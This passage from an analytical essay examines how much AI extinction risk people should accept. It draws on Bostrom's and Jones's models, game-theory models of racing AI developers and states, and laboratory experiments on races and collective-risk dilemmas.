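Many people have far more or far less than the average 40 years left to live. If success adds 20 years, someone with 8 years left can accept a risk of up to 1 − 8/28, or 71%, while someone with 60 years left can accept only 1 − 60/80, or 25%. A launch with a 50% risk of killing everyone would therefore raise the first person's life expectancy from 8 years to 14 and lower the second's from 60 to 40.

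If success brings 1,400 years of life, a person with 8 years left and a person with 60 years left can both accept risks above 95%, but they still disagree about timing. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the first should want to launch at once and the second should want to wait about 15 years.

An old person may prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake. Bostrom accepts this, but notes that young people also love their parents and grandparents, so he expects these concerns to roughly cancel out. For instance, suppose that in the 20-year example the person with 8 years left is the grandmother of the person with 60, and that each values the other's years as much as her own. Together they have 68 years without AI and 108 with it, so both now accept a risk of up to 37%. This makes the grandmother much more cautious and her grandchild somewhat less so. The calculation covers only relatives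 who are already alive, and a grandmother who also hopes for great-grandchildren has a further reason for caution.

People who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose and perhaps more to gain. If success brings a comfortable person 20 more years of the same quality, the highest acceptable risk is 33%. For someone who gains the same 20 years and whose life also becomes three times as good, it is 78%. Bostrom adds that on a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, society should launch sooner than the averages suggest. This only follows if the benefits reach the worst off, because a poor person who faces the full risk but can't afford the new medicine has no reason to want a launch. Bostrom leaves aside how the gains would be divided between countries or between developers and everyone else.

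Others might think that a life of about seventy years is already full, and that living much longer adds little. This view would favour the young, who have not yet had their seventy years, and a later launch. Bostrom rejects it because illness and loneliness are most of what makes old age unattractive today. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that many old people value time even when they are ill, but it is weak evidence of whether they would risk a grandchild's life to live centuries longer.

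### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of doom can also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One reader objected that, on that reading, his simple rule would favour killing 97% of people if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. With 8.2 billion people, the 246 million survivors would have about 344 billion years in total, more than the 328 billion that everyone would have had without the launch. Almost anyone would call this an atrocity. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, because the survivors of the massacre could have children.

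A defender of Bostrom can reply that the rule only identifies what raises life expectancy, not what is morally acceptable. Actively killing people also seems different from allowing a dangerous technology to continue, and a shared risk seems fairer than a massacre that leaves a few people alive. These distinctions explain some of the horror. But developers who knowingly launched a machine with a 97% chance of killing everyone would be doing more than allowing a danger to continue. The reply is strongest as an admission that average life expectancy cannot settle the question, and Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

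Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds that disclaimer infuriating because he thinks it lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and then disown it as merely the result of a calculation. He also objects that the models count people's well-being but ignore most of their other preferences, such as a wish for humanity to continue. He suspects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and surveys can help to check this guess. Above all, he complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

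A philosopher can fairly work out what one moral view implies without endorsing it, but Haggstrom is right about consent. A heart patient chooses her own surgery, whereas here a few developers would choose for everyone, including people who, by Bostrom's own figures, would be better off waiting. A defender of haste can answer that people dying today never agreed to wait either, but while that gives them a claim to be heard, it hardly gives them a right to endanger everyone else.

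Another complaint is that Bostrom's case suits an old, sick individual better than humanity. This is partly unfair, because his main models use the average for everyone alive, and even a young person would ultimately accept a very large risk to gain 1,400 years of life. But the complaint is stronger if the gain is smaller, or if ordinary medicine might save the young anyway.

Counting future people would change Bostrom's answer most. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that on the impersonal view, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because the future could last for billions of years and 1% of just one billion is 10 million. On that view, safety takes priority over speed whenever they conflict. He also gave his 2026 argument in outline, writing that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance safety against the chance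 that people now alive die before the benefits arrive. A preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and says the planned impersonal analysis "might never get done".

### Faster growth and longer lives

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defends accelerating AI for the sake of the billions of people alive today. He expects AI to bring them faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. Critics ask why he focuses on these benefits rather than on the next few billion years. He answers that, in his experience, almost nobody asks this about anything except AI.

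That is a reasonable defence of paying attention to living people, but it does not show that faster AI would make them better off, since extinction would kill them too. How much risk they should accept depends on what they would get in return. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), has a useful result on this.

Jones imagines a technology that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption of about $40,000. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to start using the technology. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to a little extra consumption, and they should stop using the technology when a year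 of life is worth ten years' consumption.

When people should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should run the technology for 40 years. They would then be 55 times richer, after running a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, so that Jones's measure of risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start in either case, because that risk is equivalent to losing 12% of a year's consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain.

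Jones's second model has a single risk at launch and allows AI to improve health. These are the highest risks people should accept if growth rises from 2% to 10% a year:

| Jones's measure of risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| **1.01 (almost logarithmic)** | 35% | 57% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9% figure only to 7.1%, because well-being is capped in that version of the model. Halving the death rate has a much larger effect, since longer lives and a lower risk of extinction are both measured in years of life. This weakens part of Barnett's argument. Unless people's utility is close to logarithmic in consumption, prosperity and new products justify only a small risk, and the case for accepting a large one depends on medicine.

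Jones points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. The same assumption makes Bostrom's rule favour the massacre, and Jones grants that people who reject it may want lower limits. He also leaves out the option of delaying AI until safety work makes it less dangerous. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds both this option and economic growth that doesn't depend on AI, and finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

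People also differ in how much risk they will accept. *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Jones's worry that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person. If so, they could take a risk that most people would refuse while sincerely believing that they were serving everyone.

Purely selfish reasoning also supports spending a great deal on safety. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's average income. Assuming that spending could remove at most half the risk from AI and that nobody cared about future generations, his central estimate is that Americans should spend 15.8% of national income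 each year on reducing that risk. When he varies the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the spending, spending at least 1% of national income is justified in most cases. Stanford GSB (2026) reports that 1% would be more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones saying that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Shared and private gambles

Bostrom and Jones ask what would be best if everyone shared the risks and benefits of one decision. A person deciding whether to release a model is in a different position, because she may keep much of the gain while bearing only a tiny part of the risk. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace explains that people can have good private reasons to make human extinction more likely, even though almost nobody wants it.

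One of her examples is a person who can pay $10,000 for a human lawyer or $100 for an AI one. He believes that such AI systems are slowly taking power away from humanity, and this bothers him. But his own choice adds very little to the problem, so he hires the AI and saves $9,900. In another example, someone must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet built, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the one that threatens humanity. Suppose they value humanity's future ten times as much as their career. A 1% chance of losing that future is then only as bad to them as losing a tenth of their career, and they could lose most of their career by calling off the project. Both decisions are even easier for people who believe that others will go ahead anyway.

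Jones's $10 million figure gives an estimate of the gap. Suppose an act adds a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. For the person who does it, avoiding the added chance of her own death is worth $10 million divided by a million, or $10. If each of the world's 8.2 billion people values avoiding the risk at the same amount, the total is about $82 billion.

If she earns $1,000 from the act, her net gain is $990, and the rest of the world loses about 82 million times what she earned. The exact value of a life hardly matters. At $1 million per life, her own share of the risk is worth $1 and the total is still $8.2 billion. Counting future generations would increase the world's loss but not hers.

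A much larger risk can also appeal to an executive's self-interest. By this measure, one percentage point of extinction risk costs her about $100,000, so she could profit by accepting it for a $5 million rise in the value of her shares. The cost to everyone together would be about $820 trillion. An executive who is old, or who expects to be among the first to receive the new medicine, has even less selfish reason to avoid the risk.

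In theory, a person needs little concern for others to turn down $1 million for an act with a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. She need only give other people's losses about 1/80,000 of the weight she gives her own. If she is 99% sure that a rival would do the same harm anyway, the required weight rises to only about 1/800.

But few people reason like this. AI Impacts notes that people commonly care much less about benefits to strangers in the future than about immediate benefits to themselves, and rarely give large parts of their wealth to poorer people who would gain more from it. A one-in-a-million risk is also impossible to observe, and someone who stands to earn $1 million can easily persuade herself that it is zero. A court could not make her pay the $82 billion afterwards, because after an extinction there would be nobody to sue her. Any rule meant to make her account for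 the full cost would have to apply before she acts.

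## Game-theory models of rival AI developers

The person deciding whether to take $1 million for a one-in-a-million risk only had to consider her own conscience. An AI company also has rivals, and how they respond to its restraint affects both what the company loses and how much good the restraint does.

### How much concern is enough

In the two-firm table, each firm gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A firm that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Suppose Firm A counts each of Firm B's points as worth a fraction *w* of one of its own. If B holds back, A values restraint at 3 + 3*w* and racing at 4. If B races, A values restraint at 4*w* and racing at 1 + *w*. Either way, A no longer gains by racing once *w* reaches one third, because restraint lowers A's score by one point and raises B's by three.

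Few companies care a third as much about a competitor's profits as about their own. Concern for outsiders is a more likely source of restraint, and it adds to any concern for the competitor. Suppose each racing firm does *H* points of harm to outsiders, and A gives that harm a weight of *v* and B's profits a weight of *w*. A then holds back when 3*w* + *vH* is greater than 1. In the earlier example, where *H* is 20, giving B's profits a weight of 10% lowers the weight A must give to outsiders from 5% to 3.5%.

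This calculation assumes that each firm does separate harm, so A's restraint always spares somebody, but the same catastrophe might happen whether one firm raced or both did. It also assumes that the firms choose once and can't respond to each other, and that they lose nothing in a catastrophe themselves, although one that killed their customers would end their profits too.

A single weight also leaves out the motives of the people inside the company. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but call this an abstraction and a kind of worst case. Employees and investors care how their products affect other people, and the paper argues that such motives will rarely push against responsible development. This seems too optimistic, because an executive who expects AI to cure diseases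 may hurry out of concern for patients. The paper's warning that treating companies as profit-driven can be self-fulfilling is more persuasive.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

The best-known early model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build powerful AI first, and each decides once how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. Knowing more about a rival's progress can increase the danger, because a team that sees a close rival has more reason to cut corners. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues credit the model as the first to formalise the "race to the bottom" in AI, in which teams skimp on safety to win.

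Teams in that model can't revise their decisions. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Writing after Amodei's call for slower development, they ask when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without the government making them.

Each of the two firms chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard, a yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard may grow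 as the frontier gets further ahead, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. In this model, pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by a smaller amount, so both earn more when they advance together. Suppose that safety advances at half of racing speed. A year of racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 0.4, and a year of racing by its rival lowers them at a rate of 0.2. If both race, their profits grow at 0.2 a year. If both pace, profits grow at 0.1, with no risk. Racing together therefore adds 0.1 to yearly growth and exposes both firms to the hazard. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, joint pacing pays more than joint racing when

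hazard > (1 − safety speed) × net profit growth from joint progress

which here is (1 − 0.5) × 0.2, or 0.1. That is roughly a 10% chance of disaster every year.

When the hazard is lower, neither firm wants a truce. If the hazard is 0.05 a year and the firms discount future profits at 25% a year, racing together is worth 10 years of today's profit to each firm, while pacing together is worth only 6.7. (The discount rate is high because it must exceed the growth from joint racing, or a race without disasters would be worth an infinite amount.) Yet a hazard of 0.05 means a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. At this level of risk, the two firms face no social dilemma between themselves, and only the public would want them to slow down.

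The growth rates are invented, and slower growth would lower the hazard above which joint pacing pays more. With net growth of 0.04, that cut-off would be 0.02. But the more profitable AI is, the more danger two profit-seeking firms will accept before they prefer joint pacing.

### Why a truce can fail even if both firms want one

Suppose the hazard is 0.15, so both firms would be better off pacing together. If each had to choose one speed and stick to it for ever, Firm A's payoffs, in years of today's profit, would be:

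| | Firm B paces | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A paces** | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| **Firm A races** | 10 | 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma again. Joint pacing yields 6.7 and joint racing yields 5, but A does better by racing whatever B does. A firm that paces alone is also no safer, because its rival's system becomes the frontier and exposes both firms to the full hazard.

The firms can escape this dilemma because each can see what the other does and respond. Suppose each promises to pace as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other races. If B responds immediately, A earns only 5 by racing instead of 10, so it does better to keep pacing. B's threat is believable because once A is racing, B earns 5 by racing too but only 2.5 by pacing alone.

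For the same reason, a race can sustain itself. A firm that expects its rival to race no matter what should race as well. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find three regions. In the example, with a constant hazard, they are:

- **Below 0.1**, always racing is an equilibrium, and permanent joint pacing is not.
- **Between 0.1 and 0.2**, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
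- **Above 0.2**, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

The upper cut-off is (1 − safety speed) times the growth from a firm's own progress, or 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Above it, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows, because the leader's speed determines the risk until the rival catches up.

Just below that cut-off, the leader's sacrifice can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard grows with distance and their summary measure of it is 0.9, between the cut-offs of 0.5 and 1. A firm with a slight lead would earn about 1.5% less by pacing until its rival draws level and then resuming the race than by racing throughout. A purely selfish firm would refuse to do this, but a firm with a little concern for the public might accept, though the public would gain only a short safe period.

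The firms' choice also depends on where they start. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, suppose the firms are level with each other but have already overshot the threshold. If they pause, their profits stand still and they keep running the risk until safety catches up. They prefer pausing to racing only if the wait is shorter than about 15 months. Further delay in starting safety work makes the necessary pause less attractive.

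Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 0.8 of racing speed instead of 0.5, the two cut-offs would fall from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.04 and 0.08, because firms that paced would give up much less growth. Firms in this model can't change the speed of safety research. Real companies decide how many people work on safety, so a company that wanted a truce could make one easier to sustain by hiring more safety researchers.

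### Hidden progress and social losses

All this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing, but AI companies often have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival and begins to affect profits and risk. During the delay, a firm that breaks the truce can build a lead, which it keeps after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

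The longest delay at which pacing remains an equilibrium depends on the hazard. In the example, it is about four years at a hazard of 0.15 and about eight months at 0.11, where pacing is only slightly better than racing. A purely selfish firm may therefore gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased models, because its rival then has less reason to fear a secret sprint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, such as staff from METR, a group that tests AI systems. In their version with a delay, they assume a model is harmless until the company deploys it, which probably understates the danger of secrecy.

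The firms in the model care about disaster only because it would end their profits. In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh say that if firms counted any of society's losses, pacing would be easier to support and both firms would always race in fewer cases. They don't calculate how much concern this would take, but the earlier example allows a rough estimate. At a hazard of 0.05, each firm preferred joint racing by 10 to 6.7. A firm loses that preference if it counts a disaster as an additional loss of 20 years of today's profit. For a firm earning $10 billion a year, this is $200 billion. If the disaster killed everyone, and each life were worth the $10 million that Jones uses, the loss to humanity would be $82 quadrillion, so the firm would need to give that loss a weight of only about 1/400,000.

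So even slight concern could make a firm want a truce, but wanting one isn't enough to bring it about. If B will race regardless, a firm that is level with B can't reduce the risk by slowing down, however much it cares, because B's system will set the frontier. Concern has more effect when the firm is ahead or when its rival will follow its example. Concern alone was enough in the simpler calculation with separate harms because A's restraint always spared outsiders 20 points.

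In the model, cooperation between firms can also increase the risk to everyone else. In part of the middle region, both firms can earn more by cooperating to take turns racing than by pacing, if a firm's profits grow fast enough during its own turn.

Another weakness of the model is its assumption that any disaster ends both firms' profits. A cyberattack or an epidemic could do enormous harm and leave the companies in business. The risk to the firms could then be far smaller than the risk to the public, so they might keep racing at a level of danger nobody else would accept.

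### The case for racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that controlling it would give a country a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate all the others. It also assumes that the country's security depends on who gets this advantage, and that a rival is already racing or is likely to.

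Supporters add that AGI could bring cures and economic growth, which are better sooner than later. They argue that slowing down might do little for safety, because researchers need advanced systems to study and could also use them as assistants. And if AI begins to speed up AI research, a short lead could grow quickly.

The argument for racing is strongest when the rival is certain to race and would use its victory badly. A pause would then leave the danger in place and let the more dangerous country win. Someone who cared only about humanity would have as much reason to race as a nationalist would, so the argument has to be challenged on its factual assumptions rather than by appeals to the common good.

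Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what. They argue that no opponent is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to do the same by persuading it that it must race to protect itself. They also argue that there was no real AGI race in 2025, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many advanced models. This evidence applies better to governments than to companies, which can race each other without state help.

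They also question whether the winner would gain as much as supporters of racing expect. Competitors could steal or copy the leading model, and a country about to lose the race might sabotage the winner's data centres. Dominating the world might require being many steps ahead, which is hard when catching up is easier than leading. On safety research, they note that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use if a country has made itself unable to stop.

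Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that these replies don't rule out a decisive advantage. But the replies weaken the case for racing unless the rival can't be influenced. Sabotage also carries a risk of its own, since a race that ends in attacks on data centres could lead to war.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

If the case for racing is right, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it is instead a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together, or a hare alone. Each does better hunting the stag, but only if the other does too, so a selfish player who trusts the other side will cooperate.

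They make their case by changing the payoffs in four steps. They start with 3 points each for mutual restraint, 2 each for a mutual race, 4 for a lone racer and 0 for its rival. The risks of racing reduce the mutual race to 1 point each, which gives the same table as the two firms had. Doubts about the winner's advantage reduce the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3. Finally, the benefits of cooperation raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The next table shows the smallest weight that a player must give its rival's payoff before it no longer gains by racing:

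| Payoffs at each step | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Higher risks from a mutual race** | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Less to gain from winning alone** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **More to gain from cooperation** | 0 | 1/2 |

By the last step, a player doesn't need to care about its rival to hold back, as long as it expects the rival to hold back too. If it isn't sure, holding back is still the better bet when the chance that the rival races is below two thirds. But if the rival is definitely racing, the player would have to care half as much about the rival as about itself to hold back.

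The weakness of this argument is that the numbers come from judgment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say readers should focus on the order of the payoffs and give little weight to their size. But the two sides disagree about that order, and someone who thinks victory is worth 6 points still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

Roussel and colleagues calculate where one game turns into the other. In their model, two states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 point, and a safe loss is worth 0 when the winner takes everything. Each state loses *C* points if the superintelligence is uncontrolled. The chance of this is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Racing against a state that pauses improves the odds of winning, from 50% to about 82% when the states are equally capable and have a fairly clear idea of what success requires.

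Their formulas imply that when *C* is above about 1.6, a state in that position should pause if its rival pauses. When *C* is above about 8.9, it should pause even if its rival races. Between these values, the states are in a stag hunt, and below 1.6, both race. If the loser of a safe race still receives 0.3 points, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Sharing the benefits of AI would therefore make restraint easier, because losing the race would be less bad.

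A clear lead creates a different problem, because the laggard may race even if the leader pauses. Suppose one state would win 95% of the time if both raced or both paused. The leader should then pause at any positive *C*, because it will probably win anyway. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from about 5% to 19% by racing against a leader that has paused, so it will race until *C* reaches about 3.9.

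Self-interest can therefore support a moratorium, but only if governments believe that losing control would be bad enough. Roussel and colleagues think this belief is spreading, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, and the international summits and safety institutes set up since 2023. These are weak evidence of what governments would give up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the American government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. The moratorium paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

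Its formulas also show how one optimistic state can start a race. Suppose one state puts *C*, the harm from a catastrophe, at 5 and an equally capable rival puts it at 1. The rival races whatever the first state does. The first state would pause if its rival did, but at 5 it won't pause alone, so both race. Each state acts in what it sees as its own interest, and they differ only in their estimates of *C*.

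The models disagree partly because they give the players different opportunities to respond. Roussel and colleagues let each state choose only once, so each must find restraint worthwhile without knowing what the other will do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that races as soon as they notice, which lets them sustain pacing even when the one-off version of their game is a prisoner's dilemma. The models also differ on where the danger comes from. In the moratorium model it comes from the winner, so a state that pauses and wins prevents it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it comes from whichever system is ahead, so if two firms are level, a pause by only one doesn't prevent it.

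Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit companies that release models every few months and can follow each other's progress. A model with a one-off choice fits better if the race is close to its end, since a firm can't punish a rival that has already won. Trust would then have to come from inspections or penalties already in place. Neither model shows whether the present race is a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody has measured the hazard or the value of winning. But in both models, the same players can be in a prisoner's dilemma or in a game where restraint serves their own interests, and a higher shared risk moves them towards the second.

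### When concern for others means selling more

A company that cares about the public may not want to hold back at all. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ask how an AI firm should set its prices if it values household welfare and labour-market stability as well as profit. They leave out existential risk, so their results apply to AI that is safe but can replace workers.

Under the usual rule, a firm without competitors charges a margin over its costs that depends on how readily customers would stop buying. Lehr and Restrepo multiply this margin by a number that reflects the firm's motives. The number is 1 for a firm that wants only profit. It is lower if the firm also cares about welfare, because lower prices let more people use the AI, and higher if the firm cares about workers, because higher prices slow the automation of their jobs.

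They apply the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming a firm's AI can do each job at half the cost of a worker. A firm that cares only about profit charges about 32% above cost at launch, and the markup rises to 50% in the long run as workers leave for other jobs and stop competing with the AI. A firm that would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy charges about 15% above cost at launch and 20% in the long run, so it sells considerably more AI than the selfish firm.

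Concern for the labour market can temporarily reverse this result. A firm that balances profit against stable wages but ignores general welfare initially charges even more than the profit-seeker, especially when its AI replaces low-paid workers. The difference fades as those workers find other jobs. A firm that values both welfare and stability charges 33% at launch for AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15% for AI that replaces highly paid ones, and both figures converge on 20%.

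The main result depends on the firm having no competitors. A monopolist keeps AI scarce to raise its price, so there is a lot to gain from selling more. When several companies compete, prices are already close to cost, and protecting workers becomes the main reason for a caring firm to depart from maximizing profit. The leading AI companies do compete, so Lehr and Restrepo's case for cheaper AI is weaker for these companies than the main result suggests. The paper discloses that Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic.

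Concern for other people's welfare therefore gives a firm reason to slow down when the main danger is a catastrophe, and to sell more when the main problem is that too few people can afford a safe product. A company could do both by holding back its next AI model while selling its current one cheaply. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game-theory model can't do both, because they choose only how fast to advance.

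## Laboratory experiments on races and shared risks

The firms in game-theory models always choose whatever serves their aims best. Real people may be kinder or less careful. Experimenters can test this by having people play similar games and paying them according to the result. In one recent experiment, pairs of people raced each other as rival technology companies. Older experiments, many designed with climate change in mind, tested whether groups would pay to avoid a loss that would hit all of them, or to spare people who came later.

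### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe move took a company one step forward, and an Unsafe move took it one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more within the round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their moves differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race would last nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

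At the end of the race, the winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, if the winner had made only Unsafe moves, and half as high if half of their moves had been Unsafe.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's taste for gambling, which they measured beforehand, to affect how often that player chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels.

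The researchers added the 10% version after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of players' averages, but not in the main regressions. The simple comparison treats the two members of a pair as independent, although they were reacting to each other. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

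The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They produced three findings, all exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them only after the registered predictions had failed.

The best-supported finding is that people followed their rival's last move. In the fullest regression, for a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the type of model the researchers had preregistered, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Unsafe paid 1.4 units more in each round whichever move the rival made, so the round's payoffs were no reason to copy the rival. Players may have expected the rival to keep speeding up, or resented the rival for doing so.

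The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. Players whose last move was Safe chose Unsafe more often when they were behind, but this result is barely significant in the regression that includes a player's first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the one that doesn't (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead chose it again slightly more often. The third finding, that players who opened with an Unsafe move tended to make more of them later, is also only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

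What any of this says about social dilemmas depends on the payoffs. The next table shows what a player can expect to earn by making the same move in every round, using the averages that Fernández Domingos and Han calculate:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always Unsafe, 10% maximum risk** | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| **Always Unsafe, 60% maximum risk** | 48.6 | 27.2 |
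| **Always Unsafe, 90% maximum risk** | 12.2 | 6.8 |

In the 10% version, two players who always choose Unsafe expect 61.2 units each, while two who always choose Safe expect 59. Racing makes both players better off, so this version is not a social dilemma. In the other two versions, both players do much better when both choose Safe, and a player who had to pick one move for the whole race would do best to match the rival's, as in a stag hunt.

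But players chose again every round, and playing Unsafe occasionally was very profitable. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90% version it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. A player who makes that one move can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

The experiment doesn't test concern for the common good, because the setback hurt only the winner, not the rival or anyone outside the pair. A player who cared about the rival had some reason to hold back, since speeding up could deprive the rival of the prize, but a player who cared about humanity had no more reason for caution than an egoist. The experiment also can't show that competition itself made people careless, because everyone in it had a rival.

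In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the race with language models in place of people. Over the first five rounds, the seven models' average share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for the human players. The paper warns that a valid move doesn't show that a model understands the game. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time. These results are therefore poor evidence about how people or companies would behave.

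### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, asked whether a group would reach a target when every member stood to lose if it failed. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, which would pay for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the fund reached €120, the players kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version.

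An equal share of the target was €20, which left each player with €20. If nobody paid, a player could expect to keep €36 when the risk was 10%, €20 when it was 50%, and €4 when it was 90%. So at the highest risk, even entirely selfish players could expect to keep five times as much if the group reached the target through equal shares than if nobody paid. Yet most groups missed the target, and only about half succeeded even at 90% risk, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which used the same game as a baseline.

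These groups failed to protect even their own members. A player who gives less than an equal share does best if somebody else makes up the difference, and a player who gives generously wastes the money if the group falls short.

Talking may help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that, in another collective-risk game, groups did better when members could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Free riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players who could communicate coped better when their group had fallen behind on its payments.

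### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when a group doesn't know this. Their players were 400 German university students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

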